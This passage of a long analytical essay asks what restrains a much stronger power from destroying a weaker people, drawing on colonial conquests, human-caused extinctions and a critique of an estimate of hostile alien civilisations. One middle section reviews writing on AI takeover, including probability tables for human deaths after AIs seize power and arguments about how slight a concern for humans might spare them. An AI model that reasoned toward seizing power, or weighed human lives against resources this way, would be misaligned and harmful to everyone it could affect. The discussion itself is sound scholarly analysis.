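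The Moriori, who numbered about 1,700, outnumbered the invaders. Some of the younger men wanted to resist, but a meeting of their leaders decided to keep Nunuku's law and offer to share the islands. Because their own enemies held such meetings before going to war, the Māori thought the Moriori were preparing to attack, and struck first. They killed perhaps 300 people and enslaved the rest. By 1862 only 101 Moriori were left, after years of forced labour, disease and a ban on marrying each other.

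The killing was partly due to a misunderstanding like the one in Liu's chain of suspicion, in which a peaceful people cannot prove that it is peaceful. But the invaders had come to take the islands, and under their customs conquest gave them the right to do so. Better information about the meeting might have saved some lives without saving the Moriori's land or freedom. The case also shows that a people can be in danger even if it threatens nobody.

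### Two peoples who held out

The Mapuche of southern Chile kept their independence for more than three centuries after Spain first tried to conquer them. In 1598 they killed the Spanish governor, and within six years they had destroyed or emptied every major Spanish town on the mainland south of the Biobío river. They had learned to breed and ride the invaders' horses, and they had no king or capital for Spain to capture. In 1641, at Quillín, Spain accepted the river as a frontier. Both sides continued to raid each other, but their trade in cattle, cloth and silver also grew.

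This is roughly what the models of conflict predict when the stronger side would gain little from conquest and lose a lot in the fighting. It lasted only while both conditions held. The Chilean state came to want land for wheat and settlers, and from 1861 to 1883 it occupied the region using railways, the telegraph and repeating rifles. It confined the Mapuche to reservations on about a twentieth of their former land. They survived as a people, and well over a million Chileans identify as Mapuche today.

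Livi-Bacci gives the Guaraní as an exception to the general collapse. They lived under Spanish rule, many of them in Jesuit missions that restricted their freedom but protected them from the worst demands for labour. Slave raiders from Portuguese Brazil were a greater danger, and the Spanish authorities let the missions have firearms. In 1641 a Guaraní army defeated a large force of raiders at Mbororé. The mission population grew to about 140,000 by 1732. Spain tolerated an armed subject people because they guarded a border that it lacked the means to defend.

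### Does land bring elimination and labour subjugation?

Wolfe expected that settlers who want a people's land would eliminate that people, while rulers who want its labour would keep it alive. The table compares the six main cases.

| People | How wide the power gap was | What the stronger side wanted | Whether it felt threatened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples of central Mexico | Narrow until allies and smallpox widened it | Gold, tribute, labour | Cortés's army did; Spain did not | Subjugation; population down by about 87% |
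| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Wide, though isolated farms were exposed | Pasture | Yes, by raids | Near elimination |
| Peoples of California | Very wide after 1848 | Gold, land, some labour | Yes, by raids and rumours | Mass killing and forced labour; population down by 80% |
| Herero and Nama | Wide once troops arrived | Land, cattle, labour | Yes, by the uprisings | Mass killing, then forced labour; Herero down by about 80% |
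| Moriori | Wide, because they would not fight | Land, food, labour | Briefly, by mistake | Killing and slavery; population down by about 94% |
| Mapuche | Narrow until the 19th century | Labour and gold, later land | Yes, by raids | Independence, then displacement |

Tasmania and Mexico, the two simplest cases, fit Wolfe's argument well. Tasmania was a penal colony, so its farmers had convicts to work for them and little use for the people whose land they took. Spain wanted Mexicans to work and pay, and it ruled them. But in California, among the Herero and on the Chatham Islands, the stronger side wanted both land and labour, and it killed and enslaved people at the same time. California legalised the forced indenture of Indigenous people in 1860, at the height of the killing. Some of the first victims of vigilantes there were men working on farms and ranches in Napa and Sonoma, so having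 a job didn't protect them.

Conquerors' aims predict their policies better than they predict how many of the conquered survive. Central Mexico seems to have lost as large a share of its Native population as California did, although its rulers wanted subjects and many Californian officials wanted the Native people gone. Disease explains much of this. Another reason is that conquerors as a group benefit from keeping workers alive, but whoever controls the workers in a given year profits from overworking them. A mine owner loses little when workers die if he can get more from the next village or buy them from a slave trader.

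A desire for land does not always lead to elimination either. The Mapuche lost nearly all their land but survived. They farmed and kept animals, so they could live on small reservations, though poorly, while hunter-gatherers needed most of their territory. The Mapuche were also far more numerous than the Aboriginal Tasmanians and lost their land much later.

These cases support resource logic much more than threat logic. Settlers were often afraid, but they feared raids that were already happening, and in most cases the settlers had provoked those raids by seizing land. None of these powers attacked because the weaker people might one day overtake it. That reasoning applies only when the weaker people could catch up quickly, and no colonist expected the Yuki to build an industrial army. We also can't use these cases to estimate how often contact ends badly, because they were chosen to differ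 from one another and because historians write more about catastrophes than about peaceful trading visits.

### What changes when the strangers are not human

Most of these encounters were also part of the expansion of European states and markets between 1492 and about 1910. The settlers of Tasmania and Queensland sold wool to the same buyers, read the same newspapers and shared ideas about race. The encounters are therefore closer to one large case than to several independent ones, and a different civilisation might have acted differently. The Māori and Griqua cases suggest that the pattern isn't only European, but all the cases involve only humans.

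Disease seems the part of the historical record least likely to apply to contact with extraterrestrials. European germs could infect Native Americans because both peoples were human. Baum and colleagues point out that alien germs would have evolved separately and might be unable to use anything in a human body. If they could infect us, they would be unlike anything our immune systems or doctors had dealt with, and they could also attack crops or livestock. Disease has not always helped the stronger side. In tropical Africa, malaria and yellow fever killed so many Europeans that most stayed near the coast for centuries.

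Visitors might also have little use for the things on Earth that settlers usually fight over. Life on Earth builds its proteins from molecules of one "handedness", so our plants and animals might not nourish a species built from the mirror image. A civilisation that can travel between stars has probably also solved its food and labour problems. Baum and colleagues mention stranger motives, such as religious conversion or entertainment. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane remarked that people keep sea lions partly because they can balance a ball on their noses, and humans might unknowingly have some talent that visitors would find entertaining.

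Distance also helps protect the weaker side. The gold rush brought some 350,000 people to California in about twelve years. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need 500 years to cross 50 light years, and it could hardly carry large numbers of armed settlers. But self-copying machines could do the settlers' work without arriving in large numbers.

Other differences make contact more dangerous. The peoples who held out longest did so by adopting the invaders' weapons. The Mapuche could breed Spanish horses and the Guaraní could use Spanish guns, because these skills took at most a few generations to learn. If visitors were a thousand years ahead, we might not be able to use their weapons even if we captured some. Cortés needed local allies, who could therefore bargain with him, but a civilisation with enough machines would need nobody's help. If it also had no use for human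 labour, it would lack the main reason conquerors have had for keeping the conquered alive.

An alien civilisation might also feel less for us than human conquerors felt for the people they conquered. Turchin, in *Aliens*, argues that wars between culturally dissimilar peoples have been much more likely to end in genocide, because most people are reluctant to kill other humans and find it easier once they have persuaded themselves that the enemy isn't human. Extraterrestrials would not have to persuade themselves, because we would be a different species. The Chatham Islands show that close kinship does not guarantee mercy, and Turchin's argument assumes that aliens care for their own kind roughly as humans do. But if they do, the difference between species removes one of the few restraints that sometimes worked between peoples.

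Turchin adds that even visitors who would never kill us might destroy our cultures, as missionaries and colonial schools destroyed many in the Americas. The visitors might find our treatment of the poor, or of the planet, intolerable and decide to correct it. Moral progress in the stronger civilisation would then protect our lives but not our independence.

### What humans have done to other species

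Humans have also had much greater power over other animals than over other peoples, and the animals have often fared badly. Hunters killed the last known Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, within 27 years of the naturalist Georg Steller's first description of it in 1741. The dodo disappeared from Mauritius less than a century after Dutch sailors began landing there in 1598. The sailors ate some of the birds, but the rats, pigs and monkeys that came on the ships probably did more damage by eating the eggs.

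People have rarely driven a species to extinction on purpose. Most species they wiped out died because people wanted meat, timber or farmland, or brought other animals with them. This involved no hostility, and often no decision about the species. Baum and colleagues note that people have sometimes learned that a rare species existed only after destroying it, and that an advanced civilisation might destroy humanity just as carelessly.

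When humans set out to remove an animal, it is usually because it is already doing some harm. Tasmania's sheep farmers filled the hunting grounds of the thylacine, a striped, dog-like marsupial, with sheep, as they had those of the island's Aboriginal people, and then blamed it for killing their animals. The colonial government and its successor paid more than 2,000 bounties for dead thylacines between 1888 and 1909, and the last known one died in a zoo in 1936. But humans have never wiped out a species for fear of what it might evolve into. Chimpanzees are the nearest thing to a future rival, and they are in danger because people hunt them and clear their forests. Animals do not develop new weapons within a few centuries, so this record is almost no evidence of how humans would treat a species that could.

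Humans keep some animals in large numbers because they are useful, without giving them good lives. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, far more than there could be without farming, and most of them live for a few weeks in crowded sheds. A powerful civilisation that valued something our bodies or minds produce might likewise keep many of us alive in conditions we would hate.

An important limit of the comparison is that animals cannot negotiate. A sea cow couldn't ask the hunters to stop, tell them where to find other food, promise to leave a bay or threaten to sink their boat. Humans could try all of these with any visitor that understood them. The Mapuche treaty and the Tlaxcalan alliance show that negotiation can achieve a lot when the gap in power is narrow, but the Moriori's offer to share their islands achieved nothing.

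### Caballero's estimate

*Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (Caballero, 2022) bases its estimate on the human record. It assumes that extraterrestrials are as likely to invade us as we would be to invade them once we could travel to nearby stars. The calculation has four steps.

1. Caballero counts the invasions that 51 countries carried out between 1915 and 2022, and takes each country's share of the total. The United States, with 14 of the 158, has 8.9 per cent.
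2. He multiplies each share by the country's share of world military spending, adds up the results and divides by 195, the number of countries. This gives 0.026 per cent, or 0.028 per cent as an upper limit, which he calls the probability that humanity would invade another civilisation.
3. Over about 50 years, invasions became 1.15 per cent rarer each year while energy use grew by 2.24 per cent. He extends both trends for another 260 years, until humans use 10,000 terawatts and can supposedly reach other stars. The probability falls to 0.0014 per cent.
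4. He multiplies this by 15,785, a high estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and gets 0.22 hostile ones.

The main error is in the first step, because a country's share of all invasions doesn't measure how likely it is to invade anyone. If every country had invaded ten times as often, all the shares would be the same, and so would the final answer. Dividing by 195 adds another error, because the probability would halve if the world had twice as many countries and the new ones never invaded anybody.

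The same data could support a much higher estimate. About 26 per cent of the world's countries appear on Caballero's list of invaders. If 26 per cent of 15,785 civilisations were hostile, there would be some 4,100 of them, nearly 20,000 times as many as he estimates. That figure isn't reliable either, because neither method measures how often a power attacks when it meets a much weaker people that it could attack. To measure that, we would need to count the meetings that ended peacefully as well as the invasions.

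The choice of years also leaves out nearly all the relevant history, because the conquests of Mexico, Tasmania, California, Namibia and the Mapuche country were over by 1915. The later invasions were mostly between states that had armies, allies and diplomats, and Caballero excludes civil wars. Even if invasions have become rarer since the 1960s, the reasons may include nuclear weapons and trade between countries that need each other, neither of which would restrain a civilisation that met a helpless one. Extending a 50-year trend for 260 years assumes that its causes will last and will apply to every other civilisation in the galaxy.

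Caballero then divides the 0.22 hostile civilisations by 40 billion habitable planets to find the chance that a message sent to one of those planets reaches a hostile civilisation. He prints the result as 0.0000000552 per cent, but the division gives a figure a hundred times smaller. He compares the printed figure with the yearly chance that an asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth, and concludes that we could send 18 messages before the two risks were equal. But this compares a risk per message with a risk per year, which can't be done without deciding how many messages people would send each year.

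The estimated risk is low almost entirely because there are so many planets. If the galaxy had 15,785 civilisations scattered among 40 billion planets, and all of them were hostile, a message aimed at a random planet would still have only about one chance in 2.5 million of reaching one.

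## What restrains a power that has nothing to fear?

A power that no victim, rival or witness could hurt has no reason to attack out of fear, so resource logic still applies to it but threat logic does not. A weaker people with nothing worth trading for is then safe only if R5 is false, which means that the power's own values or some outsider must restrain the power. The Athenian envoys at Melos thought that nothing would restrain such a power, but many later writers have disagreed.

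### Whether societies become kinder as they advance

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that reason drives moral progress. In his account, evolution first made humans care about their relatives and about members of their own group who could return a favour. Reason then widened that concern, because people who defend their conduct in public have to give reasons that others could accept and cannot appeal only to their own interests. Once they accept that their own interests count for no more than a neighbour's, they have no good reason to limit their concern to the tribe rather than extend it to the nation, to all humans and to animals that can suffer.

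If reasoning has this effect on any thinking being, it should affect extraterrestrials too. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests that the Golden Rule, treating others as we would like them to treat us, may be as universal as the theory of relativity. But an expanding moral circle still excludes some beings. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) reports that most writers on the ethics of alien life give moral status only to beings that can feel, a standard that would include us. A civilisation with much richer minds might instead require an ability that it has and we lack.

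Another argument for kindness is based on survival rather than reason. According to *Counting on Beauty* (2008), any civilisation that reaches its "technological adolescence" must become socially responsible or destroy itself, so those that last have learned to live in peace. They might extend this goodwill to other planets and keep young civilisations in a protective quarantine. Baum and colleagues likewise suspect that uncooperative civilisations tend to die out early.

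This process would remove civilisations whose members fight each other, but not one that keeps the peace at home and robs its neighbours. Peter Turchin makes the same distinction about human history. Over several thousand years, a person's chance of dying by violence has fallen at least tenfold, and he thinks the main reason is that humans learned to cooperate in larger and larger groups, which suppressed violence among their members. Wars between societies grew bigger over the same period, but each person's risk still fell because the societies had grown too. If that is the reason for the decline, it does not protect anyone outside the group.

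*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) faces the same difficulty. It treats morality as a set of evolved solutions to problems of cooperation and applies this idea to very advanced AI. Evolution may well favour considerate agents over callous ones where agents need each other's help, but a power that needs nothing from a weaker people has no problem of cooperation to solve with them.

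Bostrom's orthogonality thesis challenges Singer more directly. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so even if there are moral truths, an agent could know them all and remain unmoved. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) accepts that smarter agents may be more moral, but argues that anyone who relies on this has to believe three things: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and an agent that knows them will act on them. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are, the chance that all three are true is only about 34 per cent.

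*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a mind that revises its goals as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles somewhere. If orthogonality holds, it could settle almost anywhere. If there is one true morality that persuades every intelligent mind, it can settle in only one place. A middle possibility is that there are a few places to settle, and the one a mind reaches depends on where it started. A weaker people would then want to know how many of those places involve sparing the weak. Agreement among advanced civilisations would not be good news in itself, because they might all agree on something terrible.

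### Impartial values that favour elimination

Baum and colleagues point out that a universalist power, one that values everyone's welfare equally, might still destroy us. If it wanted as many lives as possible, it would compare the number Earth supports now with the number Earth could support under better management. At 100 watts each, roughly what a human body uses, the sunlight that reaches Earth could run about 1.7 quadrillion minds, or some 200,000 for every human alive. A power that could build such minds, and didn't care whose lives they were, would gain by replacing us.

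A civilisation that wanted as many different civilisations as possible to exist would have a reason to keep us, but it might also see us as a danger to the others. Baum and colleagues imagine observers who notice how fast we are expanding and how many species we have already destroyed, and who decide that they can't change our course. These observers would do best to strike early, before we had spread too far to destroy. Even a power with nothing to fear for itself could therefore attack to protect others. Some people who value ecosystems for their own sake have reasoned similarly, arguing that Earth would be better off with far fewer humans or none.

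Protection therefore depends on what the power cares about. Creating a new people can make up for killing an existing one if the power cares about the total amount of happiness or life, but not if it cares about the particular beings who already exist.

In *Being Nicer than Clippy* (2024), from a series of essays on how to treat beings whose values differ from ours, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would make humans better neighbours than an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He wants the strong to have better goals than the AI and also to respect boundaries, leaving others room to live by their own values even when the strong could use the space in ways they consider better. Without such respect, someone who would take apart other people's bodies and homes to build the happiest possible arrangement of matter is, for those people, much like the AI.

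Humans respect each other's boundaries largely because their neighbours can hit back, and they might stop if their neighbours no longer could. A far more powerful civilisation would also decide where the boundaries lie. It could, for example, carefully avoid Earth's surface while claiming that nobody owns the Sun.

Respect can also do harm if the strong misjudge what the weak want. In 1956 the American lawyer Andrew Haley coined the word "metalaw" for a system of law that would apply between all intelligent species. According to Centauri Dreams' *Toward a New 'Prime Directive'* (2012), Haley rejected the Golden Rule because aliens might differ from us so much that treating them as we would like to be treated could injure or kill them. His alternative, which Time reported from a congress in Rome, was that we must treat other beings as they wish to be treated. To follow that rule, a power would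 have to find out what we wish and decide what to do when humans disagreed.

### How little concern would be enough

A power may let a weaker people live even if it cares about them very little. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in online discussions in 2023 that an AI which had taken control of the world might spare humans even if it gave only a trillionth of its concern to the wishes of weaker beings, because keeping them alive would take so little of its resources. He thought an AI was quite likely to have this much concern, because humans have it, AI systems learn from what humans write, and a mind with many jumbled desires has many chances to include it. In *My Views on "Doom"* (2023), he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent and the chance that most humans would die because of one at 11 per cent, so he thought a takeover had about an even chance of killing most people.

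Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Cosmopolitan Values Don't Come Free* (2023) that humans want strange beings to flourish because of the particular way they evolved, and that other minds need not share this wish. Even a similar wish would probably be for something slightly different. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with his comparison to Bernard Arnault's $77. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares add that free and happy humans are unlikely to be the best way to satisfy an alien desire, even one for company, since a power that wanted pets could design better ones than humans.

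The most detailed estimates come from Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who describes it as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. Greenblatt assumes that AI systems that nobody controls have seized effectively all power. If they had no motive to keep humans alive, their industrial expansion would kill everyone as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans. Sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month, and the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.

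| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases where everyone does |
| The AIs want humans dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths, including the cases where everyone dies |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people on average, if expansion has not killed everyone |
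| All causes together | about 25% | About 50% of people on average, including the cases where everyone dies |

Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that the AIs would care at least slightly about keeping humans alive, or that others who care would pay them to do it. He also thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that so slight a motive would not be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered to them. Several of them might be racing each other, so that any one that stopped to protect humans would fall behind. Or they might never get round to it, since people and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even those that would take few resources. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70 per cent chance that such a motive exists and is enough.

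A reader who commented on the notes accepted this reasoning but put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, which lowers the 70 per cent to 12 at most. Nearly all of the disagreement is therefore about whether the concern would exist, and calculating how much the stronger civilisation would give up by showing mercy cannot settle that.

The commenter's example also shows how limited the mercy might be. If an AI loses 1 point for each person it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses, killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. The AI would slow its expansion to avoid that, but it would give the survivors only what they needed to stay alive. Greenblatt likewise warns that AIs with slight concern for people might destroy Earth's environment and keep them in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software, which could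 take a thousandth of the resources needed to preserve the planet.

These estimates apply only partly to an alien civilisation. If it were already far more powerful than us, it would not need to take over, so it would have less reason to kill people to win. But it would not have learned from human writing, so one of Christiano's reasons for expecting concern for humans would not apply. If it was impartial in the way Baum and colleagues describe, even great concern for life in general might not help us. It would have to care about us in particular, or about beings who already exist, and refuse to replace us with a trillion happy strangers.

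### A law that covers the weak

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about what a stronger party values. His 2009 Overcoming Bias essay *Prefer Law to Values* compares a future among robots far more capable than humans to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, and they look for low prices, pleasant company and laws that protect their property rather than for locals who share their opinions. If robots used the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with humans, humans could live comfortably off their property in a world they no longer ran.

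In this picture, the law protects the weak because the strong need it themselves. Suppose the weak own 1 per cent of everything. The strong would lose by taking it if breaking the law in this way raised the chance of a ruinous war among them by even 2 percentage points. The smaller the share the weak own, the smaller the risk needed to deter the strong from taking it. If the weak owned only a billionth of everything, an added risk of more than one in a billion would be enough.

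But the strong take no such risk if they all know in advance whom the law won't protect. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia had no authority over the Cherokee nation's land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. The state gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and in 1838 soldiers drove about 16,000 Cherokee west. By the usual estimate, some 4,000 of them died. The settlers kept an orderly system of property among themselves and used it to share out the land they had taken, without concluding that their own deeds were worthless.

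An alien civilisation could draw such a line even more easily, because it would belong to a different species. We would also own nothing under its law. Hanson's retired people bought their homes under existing law, whereas a civilisation meeting us for the first time could decide that Earth had no legal owner, as Britain did with Australia.

Law may also matter less to very capable beings. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture summary from the University of Oxford, argues that humans need general rules partly because they are biased, forgetful and bad at coordinating in large numbers. Agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law. They might still want rules to settle disputes with others of similar strength, but those rules need not mention anyone weaker.

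*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a reply to Hanson, gives a different reason to prefer law. A weak party can often check whether a strong one has kept a simple rule, but can hardly check whether it has good values. We already treat companies this way, because it's hard to find out whether a firm gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and nearly impossible to find out whether it weighs their interests correctly. But the reply accepts that values would probably matter most if one agent quickly became more powerful than everyone else together. A reader of Hanson's essay similarly objects that rulers throughout history have bent the law in their own favour, and that fair markets appeared only where somebody could stop them. Law restrains a power that has equals, but a single power without any would obey it only if it wanted to.

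### Someone stronger still

The strongest known power may not be the strongest there is. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a "meta-golden rule", which the writer Vernor Vinge paraphrased in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends didn't believe in it because it is so hard to say what anyone gains by following it.

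Good's rule is the opposite of what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the Tin Rule, which is to be good to superiors and do as you like to inferiors. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that bullies who follow the Tin Rule risk revenge if their victims ever become stronger than they are. A power whose victims will never catch up, or will all be dead, would not worry about revenge from them, but under Good's rule it should worry about someone other than its victims.

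We can state the gain that Vinge found hard to describe. Let *p* be the chance that a stronger power will destroy the strong side for destroying the weak, and *q* the chance that a stronger power will destroy it for sparing them. Let *c* be what sparing them costs, as a share of everything the strong side has. If it cares only about its own interests, it does better to spare them when

p − q > c

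If *c* is a billionth, as in Greenblatt's estimate, a very slight suspicion that somebody is judging its conduct would be enough. Alexey Turchin (2017) builds on this idea in *Message to any future AI*, which he wrote for future AI systems to read. He urges them to treat humans well in case the AIs are in a simulation whose makers are testing their kindness. An AI that used a millionth of a galaxy's energy for this precaution would leave humans the output of about 100,000 stars.

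Alexey Turchin answers two objections. The first is that a sensible agent ignores tiny chances of huge rewards, since otherwise anyone could manipulate it by inventing them. He replies that the chance may not be tiny, because Bostrom has argued that a civilisation like ours could well be living in a simulation. The second is that such speculations cancel out, since a judge might just as well reward cruelty, which would make *q* as large as *p*. He replies that more of the possibilities favour keeping humans alive.

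That reply is the weak point, because Liu's hunters would punish a civilisation for leaving a potential rival alive, if they punished anything at all. Dam's argument about undetected agents also applies, since an agent can't learn from its observations what an unseen one would reward. A power might reasonably guess that judges who care about the weak are more common than judges who hate them, but it would be guessing about beings it has never met.

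Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives the fullest account of who these superiors might be. A "cosmic host" is a being or group of beings whose preferences and agreements dominate the universe. It could consist of galactic civilisations, the makers of a simulation, very advanced AIs or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, since it could arise in several ways, and an infinite universe alone would be enough for one to exist. Its members might have settled on shared norms, either because advanced societies come to want the same things or because they predict each other's choices and adjust their own to match.

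A newly powerful civilisation could have prudent reasons to follow such norms, because its own fate may depend on doing so, and it could also have moral reasons. Bostrom compares it to a traveller in a railway sleeping compartment whose companions all want the window open. The traveller has some reason to respect their wishes even if he is strong enough to shut the window. If there are moral truths, beings that know far more than we do about everything else probably understand those better too.

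None of this establishes what the norms are. Bostrom lists several ways a host might count votes, including one vote for each civilisation, one for each unit of energy, and more votes for the more powerful. Humanity would have as much say as any other civilisation under the first, but almost none under the other two. He also accepts that the host may not control every region of space. A civilisation that nobody can reach, and that has no moral motives of its own, would have little reason to obey the norms.

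*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) raises a more basic objection. A norm is a standard that several parties keep because each expects the others to keep it, whereas a rule that the strong can impose on the weak with almost no effort or risk is domination. If the members of the host differ greatly in power, their "norms" may be no more than the wishes of the strongest. Even fairly equal members would find it hard to enforce an agreement when messages take centuries. They could still restrain themselves if each reasoned that others like it would make the same choice, but this works only to the extent that they think alike, and civilisations that evolved separately may not.

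### Britain and the slave trade

At least one great power has made large sacrifices for people who could do little for it in return. Britain was the leading slave-trading nation of the 18th century, and its ships had taken more than three million Africans across the Atlantic by 1807, when Parliament banned the trade. For the next 60 years Britain tried to make every other country give it up too. It paid some governments and threatened others, and it kept a naval squadron off West Africa that seized about 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. In 1850 its warships entered Brazilian harbours to attack slave ships, and Brazil soon ended its own trade.

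In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost nearly 2 per cent of national income a year for six decades, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it. The financial estimate includes the naval patrols, the harm to Britain's sugar colonies and the higher price of sugar. Rich countries now spend a much smaller share of their income on foreign aid. Britain's share was also some 20 million times the billionth that Greenblatt's AIs would have to give up.

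The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once it stopped being profitable. Kaufmann and Pape's figures count against that view, as does Seymour Drescher's finding in *Econocide* (1977) that the sugar colonies were still thriving when Parliament acted.

However, Kaufmann and Pape trace the campaign mainly to Protestant groups that saw slavery as a sin corrupting their own country, not to a growing sympathy for all of humanity. Governments needed these groups' support because the main parties were closely matched. Without that political balance, the same beliefs might have achieved much less. A foreign people could not count on a stronger power having either the beliefs or the balance.

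The campaign also came late and covered only some of Britain's victims. In 1833, when Parliament voted to end slavery in most of the empire, colonial officials were moving the last free Aboriginal Tasmanians to Flinders Island. Parliament granted £20 million in compensation to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. The enslaved also posed some threat, and a great revolt in Jamaica in 1831 had persuaded many in Britain that slavery could not last.

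Moral concern also became a reason for ruling others. Britain cited the suppression of the slave trade as a reason for both bombarding Lagos in 1851 and annexing it in 1861. This is a precedent for Peter Turchin's fear that morally advanced visitors would reorganise our society. Such visitors might also be right about the evil they came to end, as Britain was about the slave trade.

### Leaving isolated peoples alone

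Since the 1980s, Brazil has tried to stay away from isolated peoples. Before that, agents of its Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, left knives, pots and cloth in the forest to draw them into contact, often because a road or ranch was planned nearby. Many of the people they contacted then died of disease. FUNAI contacted the Panará in 1973, during the building of a highway, and two years later only 79 of them were left.

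In 1987 the explorer Sydney Possuelo and others persuaded FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, to stop initiating contact with isolated peoples. Since then its agents have looked for signs of these peoples from the air and on foot, and have tried to keep outsiders off their land. The agents make contact only if the people seek it or face immediate danger. This policy is close to the quarantine that *Counting on Beauty* predicts from advanced extraterrestrials. The people FUNAI protects have no weapons that could threaten the Brazilian state, and they do not trade with it.

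The policy can work. FUNAI believes that an isolated people in the Massaco territory, near the border with Bolivia, has at least doubled in number since the early 1990s, to perhaps 200 or 250. But restraint on this scale requires much more than slight concern, because Indigenous territories of all kinds cover over 13 per cent of Brazil, while Indigenous people make up less than 1 per cent of its population.

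In other places protection came too late. Gunmen working for ranchers had killed nearly all of one people in the state of Rondônia before FUNAI found its last survivor in 1996. The agency closed about 8,000 hectares of forest to outsiders and watched over him from a distance for 26 years. He refused all contact, and outsiders never learned his name or his people's name. FUNAI agents found him dead in his hammock in 2022.

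*Uncontacted Peoples: At the Edge of Survival* (2025), a report by the Indigenous rights group Survival International, counted at least 196 uncontacted peoples in ten countries, most of them in Brazil. The group warned that half could disappear within ten years if governments and companies did nothing. Loggers threatened about 65 per cent of the peoples, miners about 40 per cent and agribusiness about 20 per cent. The ten-year figure is a campaigner's forecast, and nobody can survey such peoples closely, but the threats the report lists come from outsiders who want wood, gold and land, almost none of whom fear the people who live there.

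Some scientists doubt that leaving people alone is kind. Robert Walker and Kim Hill, who had helped count the epidemics that followed contact in Amazonia, argued in *Science* in 2015 that small isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run, and that well-planned contact with doctors present would save more lives. The anthropologist Magoroh Maruyama, whom *Xenology* quotes, objected to the belief that thousands of years have made a culture perfect and that outsiders must therefore never disturb it. Cultures change even when outsiders leave them alone. Critics of planned contact reply that governments seldom keep doctors in the forest for the years it would take, and that isolated peoples who flee from strangers or shoot arrows at them have shown fairly clearly that they don't want contact.

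Most of the danger comes from people whom the Brazilian state has forbidden to enter. Its policy restrains its own officials but not all miners, and enforcement weakens when a government cuts the agency's budget or sides with the ranchers. An alien government that had decided to leave Earth alone would also have to police its own prospectors from many light years away.

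## What does the silence of the sky tell us?

A civilisation that couldn't restrain its own prospectors would eventually leave traces around many stars. Astronomers have looked for traces of other civilisations since 1960 and found none. How much we can conclude from this depends on what their searches could have detected.

### Searches for waste heat

Waste heat is the hardest trace to hide. If a civilisation captured the light of a star or galaxy, the waste heat would make that star or galaxy unusually bright in the infrared. In 2015 *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* examined about 100,000 galaxies and found no clear case. But ordinary dust also glows in the infrared, so the survey could rule out only civilisations using more than about 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight.

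Later surveys are more sensitive. If a search would have detected something in any of *n* objects but finds it in none, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in *n* have it. (If the true share were 3/*n*, the chance of finding none would be about e⁻³, or 5 per cent.) *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) applies this rule to 19,617 galaxies and concludes that fewer than 1 in 6,000 can be turning a fifth of a typical galaxy's starlight into heat at around room temperature.

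In August 2026 the fifth paper of *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* modelled the stars, dust and black holes in each of 129 galaxies. These explained the light from every galaxy without any waste heat from a civilisation. In galaxies that form few new stars, the method could have detected a civilisation using only 4 or 5 per cent of the starlight. Because the sample is small, the result shows only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have a quarter of their starlight captured by collectors.

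For a while, individual stars looked more promising. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, a search based in Sweden, picked out seven possible Dyson spheres from about five million stars, and later added three more. All ten are small, dim stars with more infrared light than expected. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the James Webb Space Telescope observed two of them and found a dusty galaxy almost directly behind each. The older infrared telescope used in the search had blurred each star and galaxy together.

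The project had expected few galaxies to lie behind its stars by chance. Its calculation covered the 200,000 stars that the older telescope had detected in the infrared, and implies only about two cases. But some of those stars may have been detectable only because a galaxy lay behind them. A calculation using all five million stars gives about 60 cases, although Zackrisson and colleagues think other checks would have removed many of these. A companion paper, also called *Project Hephaistos* (2026), now treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for all ten candidates.

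### Searches for radio signals

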